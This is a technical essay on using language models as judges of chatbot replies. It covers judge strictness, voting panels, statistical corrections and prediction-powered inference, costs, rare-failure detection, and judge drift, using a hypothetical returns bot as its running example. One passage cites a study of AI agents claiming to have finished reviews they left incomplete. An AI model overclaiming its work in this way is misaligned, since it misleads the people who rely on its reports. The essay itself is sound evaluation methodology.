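Judges can differ in how strictly they grade the same replies. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the replies of 20 models to 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench. The three judges ranked the models almost identically. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini's average score was 0.12 higher than Claude's, while only 0.017 separated the top five models. If the shop graded its old bot with one judge and its new bot with another, the difference in strictness could hide any real change.

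*MeditronFO* reports that the gap between its judge and GPT-4.1 depended on the type of criterion, so subtracting a fixed number from the scores wouldn't correct for it. Inspect Evals' results also suggest this. With GPT-4o mini as judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% on HealthBench's hard subset, against 2% in OpenAI's paper, but its error rate on the subset of agreed criteria was also higher (21.8% against 12%). Inspect Evals used new replies to only 250 conversations from each subset, so the judge may not explain all of these differences.

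Changing the judge can also widen the gap between two bots, especially when one was trained on verdicts from a model related to the old judge. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) compares models trained on verdicts from different judges. With GPT-4o mini grading HealthBench, the model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts scored 33.5% and the one trained on DeepSeek's scored 33.8%. When a judge from another company graded the same replies, the scores were 28.5% and 33.2%, so the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.7 points. The ranking of the models stayed similar.

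A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets. Only two of the 18 upgrades from one model to the next brought a statistically significant gain. Both gains came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, which raised accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs from 46% to 62%. No upgrade between MiniMax releases changed accuracy on the paired comparisons by more than about 2 points, and no judge was best on all four datasets.

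Before switching judges, the shop should run the old and new ones on the same calibration set. To compare this month's bot with last month's, it should also have the new judge grade last month's saved conversations.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Voting helps only if the judges are right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time.

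Judges often make the same mistakes, though, because some replies are hard for all of them. Yang and colleagues describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the judges are always wrong together. In their model, each reply has its own probability q that a judge grades it correctly, and q varies between replies according to a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1.

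Here p is the average accuracy of one judge. When ρ is high, q is close to 1 for most replies and close to 0 for the rest, so further votes mostly repeat the first one. For judges that are right 80% of the time, the model gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 81% | 81% |

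When Yang and colleagues ran the same judge several times on LLMBar, the correlation between its votes was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models. The formula for independent votes was typically off by 8 points there, and the correlated model by less than 1. The smallest Qwen judge had an accuracy of 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent votes would have made this judge slightly worse because it was right less than half the time, so the example shows only that repeated votes changed its accuracy very little.

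Mixing models from different companies should help more, but in the audit these panels also did worse than independent votes would have. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging different models consistently beat running one model several times, although some models from the same company gave very similar verdicts. The study's reference labels came partly from models, which may have favoured the mixed panels.

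A panel doesn't have to use a majority vote. Suppose three independent judges each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

| Flags needed to fail a reply | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 73% |
| Two | 90% | 97% |
| Three | 51% | 99.9% |

The shop might accept one flag if a supervisor reads every flagged reply, but might require all three if software blocks the reply automatically. Shared errors bring every row closer to the 80% and 90% of a single judge, so the shop has to measure the whole panel on its calibration set.

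Judges can also debate before their final vote. In the audit, when a small Qwen model debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy on LLMBar rose 24 points between the first and last rounds, reaching 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the debate was no more accurate than the better judge. The software recorded a vote for the first reply whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the 24-point gain may therefore come from replacing these default votes.

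A cheaper way to use a panel is to send a supervisor the replies on which the judges disagree. She should also read a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because the judges can all be wrong about the same reply. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of replies and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, all three will be wrong together on about 13% of replies, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

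## What an imperfect judge's verdicts are worth and what they cost

A better rubric or a panel can reduce a judge's errors, but some will remain. The fifth premise of the case for a judge is that developers can measure the remaining error and allow for it for less than more human grading would cost. This depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the supervisors' and what each kind of verdict costs.

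### Two bots with the same score

Suppose the judge flags 20% of replies from both the old returns bot and the new one. Its specificity is 90% for both bots, but its sensitivity is 70% for the old bot and only 50% for the new one, because faults are harder to spot in the new bot's long replies. The two bots get the same score, even though about 17% of the old bot's replies are faulty, compared with 25% of the new one's.

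The judge's flags are a mixture of failures it caught and false alarms. If π is the true failure rate, then

flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving this for π gives the corrected failure rate:

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the old bot, this is 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. For the new bot, it is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They count a correct reply as the positive case, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity used here, and vice versa. They also show that the raw score is too high when failures are uncommon, because false alarms then outnumber missed failures, and too low when failures are common. With the judge's error rates for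 the old bot, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true failure rate of 25%.

The correction is still necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems, using biased judges. A standard significance test should find a difference in about 5% of such comparisons, but in one case, with a judge whose kappa was 0.81, it found one in about 37%.

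### The uncertainty in the correction

The shop doesn't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It has to estimate them from a calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[F(1 − F)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

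Here F is the share of replies the judge flagged, out of the n that only the judge graded. Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ failing replies and m₀ good ones. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 of the old bot's replies, and both the judge and the supervisors grade another 200, of which about 33 fail. The margin is 7.8 percentage points, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%. If the shop treated the judge's error rates as known exactly, it would report a margin of only 1.3 points. Running the judge on another million replies would hardly narrow the true margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the supervisors' 200 labels.

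In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favourable because the corrected accuracy is 0% and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge had passed half of the replies instead of 30%, their formula would require nearly 900 labels.

The supervisors' 200 verdicts alone would have given a margin of 5.2 points, so in this example the shop would have done better to ignore the judge. The correction uses those verdicts only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out their direct count of how many of the 200 replies failed.

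Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human grading alone. If the judge can grade unlimited replies and its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, and 85% is enough only when half of the replies fail. At 90%, the true failure rate must be between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

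### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It averages the judge's verdicts on many replies, then adds the average difference between the human verdict and the judge's on a small random sample.

Suppose the judge flags 20% of 10,000 replies. The supervisors grade a random 200 and fail 36 of them (18%), while the judge flags 42 of the same 200 (21%). The judge's rate is 3 points too high on that sample, so the estimate for all replies is 20% − 3%, or 17%.

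A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human ones. For the old bot it is about 0.5, which gives 18% + 0.5 × (20% − 21%), or 17.5%.

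These are the margins of error for the old bot, with 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts in each method that uses the judge:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7.8 points |
| Human labels only | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±4.3 points |

The ranking holds beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the correction formula in large samples. They also show that for pass or fail verdicts, no other standard method can improve on prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

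### How many labels a judge is worth

The gain depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weight, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. The judge's verdicts account for a share r² of the variation in the human verdicts, so the human labels only have to settle the rest.

| r | What 200 labels are worth |
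|---|---|
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

A correlation of 0.7 between the judge's verdicts and the labels roughly doubles the value of the labels, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by about five. The correlation is 0.56 for the old returns bot and 0.43 for the new one, so adding the judge makes each label worth 1.45 labels for the old bot and 1.23 for the new one. The gain tends to shrink when failures are rare.

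With a limited number of judge verdicts, Arawjo uses this formula for the effective number of labels:

effective labels = L / (1 − r² × (1 − L/N)),

where L is the number of human labels and N the total number of replies the judge grades. With 200 labels, 20,000 judge calls and r = 0.7, the result is 388, so a larger run could add only about four more.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4, where the average gain was about 1.6 times. Below 0.2, the gain can be close to nothing. For pass or fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge's r² is 0.31 for the old returns bot, where it would be modestly useful, and 0.19 for the new one, where it would be almost useless.

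### Building the calibration set

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the replies that the shop wants to measure. A set in which half the replies are failures, which the shop may already have for testing the judge, would give the wrong answer. At the judge's error rates for the old bot, the judge would flag 40% of that set and the supervisors would fail 50%. Adding the 10-point difference to the 20% of live replies that the judge flags gives 30%, when the true failure rate is 16.7%.

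The correction formula would still give 16.7%, because it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the formula was the only one of five methods that stayed accurate when the calibration set and test set had different failure rates. But the failures in the calibration set have to be as hard to spot as those in live conversations. If the supervisors picked obvious ones, the sensitivity estimate will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

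The shop also has to keep the calibration set separate from the replies it uses to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge would fit the calibration replies better than new ones, and the shop would underestimate the judge's errors. Arawjo applies this even to informal changes, such as rewording the rubric after looking at a few disagreements. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system and reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the method to work at all, and with 30 labels the old bot's margin of error would still be about 11 points.

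Each bot needs its own labels. If the shop measured the judge's sensitivity on the old bot and used 70% for both, it would conclude that both fail 16.7% of the time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing a calibration set can do more damage than that. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the estimated lead in points:

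| Judge | Raw verdicts | Correction with shared error rates | PPI++ with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A correction that uses the same error rates for both models divides the raw gap between them by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That number is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so the correction widens the gap even when it favors the wrong model. The 95% intervals for this shared correction excluded zero, so a reader would have had no hint that the wrong model was ahead. PPI++ favored the right model but overstated its lead.

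On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero, while PPI++ put the gap at less than a point. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between the models.

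### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. It applies when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the replies of the model it grades. Then r² is at most 0.5, so a set of human labels combined with judge verdicts is worth at most twice as many human labels alone, however many verdicts the developers collect. The theorem assumes pass or fail verdicts, a random sample of human labels and an estimate with no systematic error.

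A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the bot raises at least as many false alarms as it catches failures, so its precision can't exceed 50%. Suppose a bot fails on 10 of 100 replies, and the judge gets 12 of its 100 verdicts wrong. If the judge catches 7 failures and misses 3, its other 9 errors must be false alarms, so 9 of its 16 flags are wrong.

For pass or fail verdicts, the squared correlation is the product of two fractions:

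r² = (precision − π) / (1 − π) × (sensitivity − F) / (1 − F).

If precision is at most 0.5, the left-hand fraction is at most 0.5. The right-hand fraction is never more than 1. So for any such judge that flags a larger share of failing replies than of good ones, r² is at most 0.5, and 1 / (1 − r²) is at most 2. The actual gain can be much smaller, and in the example with 16 flags each label is worth only 1.3.

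In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, using a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the reduction was less than half for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but Llama 3.1 405B still saved less than half of the labels when it graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

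A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can also rank them in the wrong order if nobody corrects its verdicts. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the judge's own answers, 80 of them correct, serve as the answer key. Model A gets those 80 questions right and 5 others, while Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 others. A model loses a point for each question that it got right and the judge got wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, even though B answered 10 more questions correctly.

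The limit doesn't hold if grading is easier than the task. The returns bot's judge can have the order record, the policy and the deadline the shop's software calculated, which makes checking a reply easier than handling the conversation. The limit also doesn't apply when a strong model grades a cheaper one, as many shops would do to save money. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half as many errors as the bot could make each label worth up to four, and one with a quarter as many, up to eight.

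These are only upper limits, so a shop has to measure r on its own replies. The old returns bot gets 16.7% of replies wrong, and its judge misgrades 13.3%. Because the judge is more accurate than the bot, a label could in theory be worth 2.5, but it is actually worth 1.45.

### What the judge costs

Companies charge for language models by the token, which is often a word or part of one. Norman and colleagues list April 2026 prices for their 21 judges, ranging from $0.15 per million tokens read for GPT-4o mini to $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those prices, reading a 3,000-token conversation cost between $0.00045 and $0.015. Soumik reports similar costs for whole verdicts, about $0.001 to $0.015.

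Norman and colleagues left out the cost of output because their judges wrote only short verdicts. Output can matter more than input when a judge reasons at length. Suppose each output token costs five times as much as an input token, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The shop also follows the advice to ask about each criterion in a separate call, and has four questions:

| Cost of grading a million conversations | At $5 per million input tokens | At $0.15 per million input tokens |
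|---|---|---|
| Reading each conversation once | $15,000 | $450 |
| The same, plus 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $40,000 | $1,200 |
| The same, with four separate questions | $160,000 | $4,800 |

Showing pairs in both orders would double the bill, and a panel of three similar judges would triple it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns that prompt length, output limits, hidden reasoning and changes in vendors' prices affect how much a cheap judge saves. A shop should use its provider's current prices in this calculation before choosing a model.

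The shop can estimate its failure rate from a sample of conversations, and it needs to grade every conversation only if it wants to act on each one. Human verdicts on a million conversations would cost $5 million at $5 a label, but comparing the judge's cost with that figure overstates the savings if the shop only wants a failure rate.

Delay matters mainly when the judge checks a reply before the customer sees it, because the customer then has to wait for both models. When the judge grades finished conversations, no customer is waiting. At two seconds a call, 20,000 calls would take 11 hours one after another, or about 13 minutes with 50 running at once. A supervisor who needs six minutes per conversation would take 39 hours to label 392 conversations and 20 hours to label 200.

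### People alone or people with a judge

At r = 0.7, 200 human labels with a judge are worth about as much as 392 without one. If a label costs $5 and the judge reads 20,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens, the options compare like this, leaving out the judge's output:

| Method | Human labels | Judge calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $1,960 | None | $1,960 |
| People and a judge at $5 per million tokens | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 |
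| People and a judge at $0.15 per million tokens | $1,000 | $9 | $1,009 |

Using the expensive model as the judge saves $660, and using the cheap one saves $951 if it also reaches a correlation of 0.7. If the expensive model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at the price assumed above, its cost rises to $800 and the saving falls to $160. If its correlation is only 0.5, the labels are worth 266 human labels instead of 388. People could provide 266 labels for $1,330, so the expensive model would save only $30 even without reasoning.

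Twenty thousand calls are also more than the shop needs at the higher price. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best way to split a budget between a cheap grader and an expensive one. If the shop first converts the judge's verdicts into well-calibrated probabilities, the best share of replies to send to people is

√[(cost of a judge call / cost of a human label) × (1 − r²) / r²].

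If a judge call costs $0.015, a label costs $5 and r = 0.7, the best share of judged replies to label is 5.6%, or about one in 18. The shop would then buy 209 labels and about 3,700 judge calls for $1,101, and its estimate would be as precise as the one that cost $1,300. With the cheap judge, the best share is about one in 100, so 200 labels for 20,000 calls is almost exactly right.

The tables leave out the cost of setting up the judge. Suppose the shop spends $500 on labels for improving the prompt and $800 on an engineer's time. If the judge saves $660 per estimate, the shop recovers this money after two estimates. If it needs only one, paying the supervisors to grade more replies is cheaper. A shop that measures every new version of its bot would recover the setup cost quickly, provided the same rubric keeps working.

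A shop could also train its own small judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained judges can outperform leading general models while being smaller. But a judge trained on this year's replies may grade next year's less well, so the shop should budget for retraining as well as for new calibration labels.

The case for a judge gets stronger as human labels become more expensive. Unell and colleagues report that oncologists can charge up to $500 an hour for grading. At six minutes a reply, that is $50 a label, so 392 labels would cost $19,600, while 200 labels plus the expensive judge would cost $10,300.

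### Sending uncertain cases to a better grader

So far, people have graded a random sample of replies, but they can often learn more by grading the ones that are difficult for the judge. The same approach can work with graders other than a judge and a person, as long as one is cheap and the other is better. For example, a shop could send a small model's uncertain cases to a large model, and the large model's uncertain cases to a supervisor.

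The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues sends each reply to a person with a probability that rises with the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives a probability g that a reply fails, the judge's expected squared error is g × (1 − g), and the chance of sending the reply to a person should be proportional to the square root of that error. A reply with g = 50% is then about 2.3 times as likely to go to a person as one with g = 5%. Above a certain level of uncertainty, every reply goes to a person.

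People have to check some of the judge's confident verdicts, just as they do with a panel's unanimous ones. Suppose the judge is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 replies and confident about the other 900, of which it flags 45 as failures. The supervisors grade all 100 uncertain replies and fail 40. They also grade a random tenth of the confident ones and find 2 failures that the judge passed, but no false alarms. Each of those 2 represents 10 replies, so the judge probably missed about 20. The estimated failure rate is (45 + 20 + 40) / 1,000, or 10.5%, compared with 8.5% without the check on confident verdicts.

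Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. It estimated GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of 5 points for about 40% of what the expensive grader alone would have cost. Both graders were language models. The expensive one was the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. The result is therefore stronger evidence for saving money on an expensive model judge than for saving human labels.

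They also tried the method with human verdicts on whether answers were correct and supported by a document. Choosing uncertain cases was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the cheap grader's estimated uncertainty varied little between answers. A version given the true errors often did much better, so poor estimates of uncertainty were part of the problem. Random selection at the best rate still beat using only the expensive grader in all their experiments, and it is simpler to run than choosing uncertain cases.

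Leaving out the uncertain replies would be cheaper, but Dorner and colleagues warn that this can bias the comparison. If the judge is uncertain more often about the new bot's long replies, and many of those replies are faulty, dropping them makes the new bot look better than it is.

If the shop needs a verdict on every conversation, it can save money by sending only the uncertain cases to the expensive judge. Having that judge read a million conversations costs $15,000. Instead, the cheap judge could read all of them for $450, the expensive judge could read 100,000 uncertain ones for $1,500, and supervisors could grade 1,000 for $5,000. The total is $6,950, most of it for the supervisors' grading. Some of those 1,000 should again come from the conversations that the cheap judge graded with confidence.

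## Finding rare failures in live conversations

A judge can be accurate enough to estimate how often a bot fails and still be a poor alarm for individual failures. Suppose the returns bot sends a million replies, and 100 of them contain a serious mistake, such as telling a customer to keep using a lamp with a bare wire. The judge flags 95% of these failures and only 1% of the good replies:

| | Truly failing | Truly good | Total |
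|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags as failing | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Judge passes | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Of the 10,094 replies the judge flags, 95 are real failures, so its precision is 0.9%. If each flag takes six minutes to review, supervisors would need about 1,000 hours to find those 95 failures. If 10% of replies failed, the same judge's precision would be 91%.

The general formula is

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)],

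where π is the share of replies that fail. When π is tiny, nearly everything depends on the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity. A judge that caught all 100 failures would still have a precision of only 1%. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To show that it was that low, the shop would need some 32,000 good replies on which the judge raised no false alarm at all.

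Failures this rare can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same rate as in the example. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch enough of these conversations. It also tests its models on deliberately difficult scenarios, because these are rare in live traffic.

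### False alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed reviewers at MagicSchool, whose AI tools handle millions of messages a month from teachers and pupils. The company runs 21 judges, each with a rubric for one kind of failure. The judges grade replies after the fact, and analysts review the flags to decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system handles urgent safety alerts.

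Over six months, the judges gave 2.5 million verdicts, of which 140,000 were failures. A second judge model re-examined those failures and confirmed 6% of them. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the analysts had to spend time checking that the replies had not become worse.

The company made three changes:

1. It ran most judges up to five times on each reply and raised a flag only if every run failed the reply. The software stops at the first pass, so a good reply usually costs about one call. Replies with split verdicts go on a separate list with lower priority.
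2. It chose the judge model separately for each criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades 12 of the 21, mostly on tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 grades eight, including maths and broken formatting, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades one.
3. It rewrote most rubrics so that only clear and material failures count. The old rubric for flattery failed a reply for three phrases of praise close together, even if the reply also corrected the pupil's work. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must be obvious on a first reading and crowd out the teaching.

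To test the changes, the team ran the old and new judges on Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to 2,482 invented prompts, most designed to be difficult. The old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct (0.6%). The new judges raised 88, of which 43 were correct (48.9%). False flags fell by 99%. Correct flags rose partly because the team had also made nine rubrics stricter about the failures it cared about most.

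Two judges, one for shallow explanations and one for phrases typical of AI writing, produced more than 60% of the old flags. Each had flagged around half of all replies. The team did not test the three changes separately, but its records suggest that the rubrics were the main cause of the improvement. For example, the reading-level judge went from flagging 11% of replies to none, with a single run.

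The 48.9% precision is probably higher than live traffic would give, because the team chose its settings on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure precision. If live conversations had the same false-alarm rate but a tenth as many failures, precision would be about 9%. The false-alarm rate could also change. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a method for finding omissions in clinical notes raised false alarms on 2.7% of constructed notes and 22.4% of real ones. Some of the real notes counted as clean may have had omissions, however.

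### Whether the stricter judges missed anything severe

MagicSchool also built 570 severe test cases, such as a reply that gives feedback on an essay and ignores the pupil's mention of self-harm. The new judges caught all of them, while the old ones had caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the criterion. Testing on these cases during development led the team to reject a rubric that passed a reply to a pupil in distress.

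A perfect score on this set is weaker evidence than it sounds. The cases were synthetic and deliberately clear-cut, and the team dropped any that people found borderline. It also dropped cases on which people and judge models disagreed, which removed some of the failures that are hardest for judge models to catch. For the most critical criteria, the team accepted only settings that caught every case, so the accepted settings were bound to score perfectly.

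The sets were also small, with 12 to 79 cases per criterion. When a judge catches 12 out of 12 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate extends down to 73.5%. A judge that missed one severe failure in ten would still catch all 12 about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't measure how many moderate or borderline failures the judges miss.

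Requiring every run to agree is likely to miss some real failures. Suppose a judge fails a clearly dangerous reply in 99% of runs and a subtly tactless one in 80%. All five runs will fail the dangerous reply 95% of the time (0.99⁵) but the tactless one only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The lower-priority list of split verdicts may therefore include many real failures, and analysts should read a sample of it.

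The rewritten rubrics can have the same effect. Six of them count a failure only if it dominates the reply, which makes sense for flattery or writing style. The returns shop couldn't use that rule for deadlines, because one wrong date in an otherwise excellent reply can make the customer miss her refund. MagicSchool did not apply it to factual accuracy or safety either.

### Why repeated runs make the same mistakes

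If a judge's false alarms were independent across runs, requiring all three of three runs to flag a conversation would reduce a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million. When MagicSchool used three runs instead of one on three critical criteria, with the same rubrics, flags fell by only about 40%.

Judges tend to repeat their mistakes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review unfinished. Its verdict was the same in all eight runs for 705 of them. Most of the other 69 depended on the fine distinction between claiming to have finished and merely failing to mention the gap. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two older models, whose verdicts never changed on many questions and were close to random on others.

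Rerunning a judge can filter out only the verdicts that change between runs. Suppose a judge raises 10,000 false alarms. Half come from a misreading of the rubric that it repeats every time, and half from borderline replies that it fails in 50% of runs. If a reply stays flagged only when it fails every run, two more runs would leave all 5,000 of the first group and about 1,250 of the second. That is close to the reduction at MagicSchool. Even a hundred more runs would leave the first 5,000, because the judge misreads the rubric the same way each time.

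*SynthAVE* (2026) uses a formula for how many independent votes a group of n verdicts is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At 0.7, roughly what Yang and colleagues measured for repeated runs of the MiniMax judges, five runs are worth 1.3 votes. Using different models helps less than one might hope, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine of them were worth about two.

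### Criteria that a program might take over

Of the 43 correct flags in MagicSchool's final test, 16 were for malformed replies and 14 for replies that broke off early. A program could probably have found many of these. Several other criteria are at least partly checkable:

| Failure | What a program could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reply cut off | Whether the model hit its length limit | A reply that stops early for another reason |
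| Malformed reply | Whether tables, links and brackets are complete | Sections in a confusing order |
| Maths error | Every calculation it can extract | A correct sum that answers the wrong question |
| Language too advanced | Word and sentence length | A hard idea in short words |
| AI-style phrases | A list of known phrases | New phrases |

The paper reports no comparison with such programs. Without the flags for malformed and cut-off replies, the remaining judges were right on 13 of 58, or 22%. Twenty of their 45 false alarms came from the judge that checks whether a reply covers everything the user asked for. (A table caption in the paper calls those 20 flags correct, but that would bring the total above 43.)

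Most of the other criteria, such as flattery, bias and emotional attachment to the bot, depend on meaning, so a program could do little more than flag replies for review.

### When the live judge changes

A sudden fall in the pass rate, like the one at MagicSchool, could mean either the bot or the judge has changed. Rerunning the judge on the calibration set, which the bot can't affect, would show which one it was. Li (2026) does this continuously in *Who Drifted* by mixing a fixed set of human-labelled replies into those the judge grades each day.

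A common way to detect a change in the judge's scores on these replies is to run a significance test at the 5% level after every new verdict. Each test can raise a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of tests. In Li's simulations, this method raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li instead keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each regraded reply, the software multiplies the total by

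1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap),

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight set from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, this factor averages 1, and the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team looks. If the judge has become stricter, the new gaps are smaller and the total tends to grow. A second total with the signs reversed detects leniency. Watching both raises the threshold to 40.

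This method detected an unannounced change from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the bot. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, which also lowered the bot's scores, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. The tests used existing datasets instead of a live product. The fixed replies need to include some of the rare failures, or the shop won't notice if the judge stops detecting them.

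A new version of a judge can be more lenient than the old one, or fail to separate good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each, and it didn't have this problem with code reviews. Before a team switches judges, Zhang and Yang suggest comparing the old and new ones on about 200 calls using the team's own kind of material. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores. If the ranking has changed, it should regrade the old replies. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it.

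### An alarm that never goes off

A judge that flags nothing may still be missing failures. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automatic gate passed all 100 test conversations with a coffee company's ordering bot, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction formula can't help here, because with no flags it gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

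In one set of 220 conversations, the judge did note a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed them all because the developers had never connected it to the judge's scores. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. The rubric also had no category for cart or order-confirmation mistakes, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about them under "brand voice". The returns shop can look for such faults by regularly sending a few known failures through the live system and checking that they reach a supervisor.

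### Random samples, complaints and cheap filters

Even the judge with a precision of 0.9% is much better than picking conversations at random. Supervisors who read the 10,094 replies it flagged would find 95 failures, while the same number of random replies would contain about one. A random sample of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including any. Random samples are still useful because every other method favours failures somebody has already thought of. For this reason, *Q* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), a page of advice on choosing conversations to review, recommends keeping some random ones in every batch. To find a known but rare failure, it suggests searching for signs that often accompany it, such as repeated attempts to use a tool.

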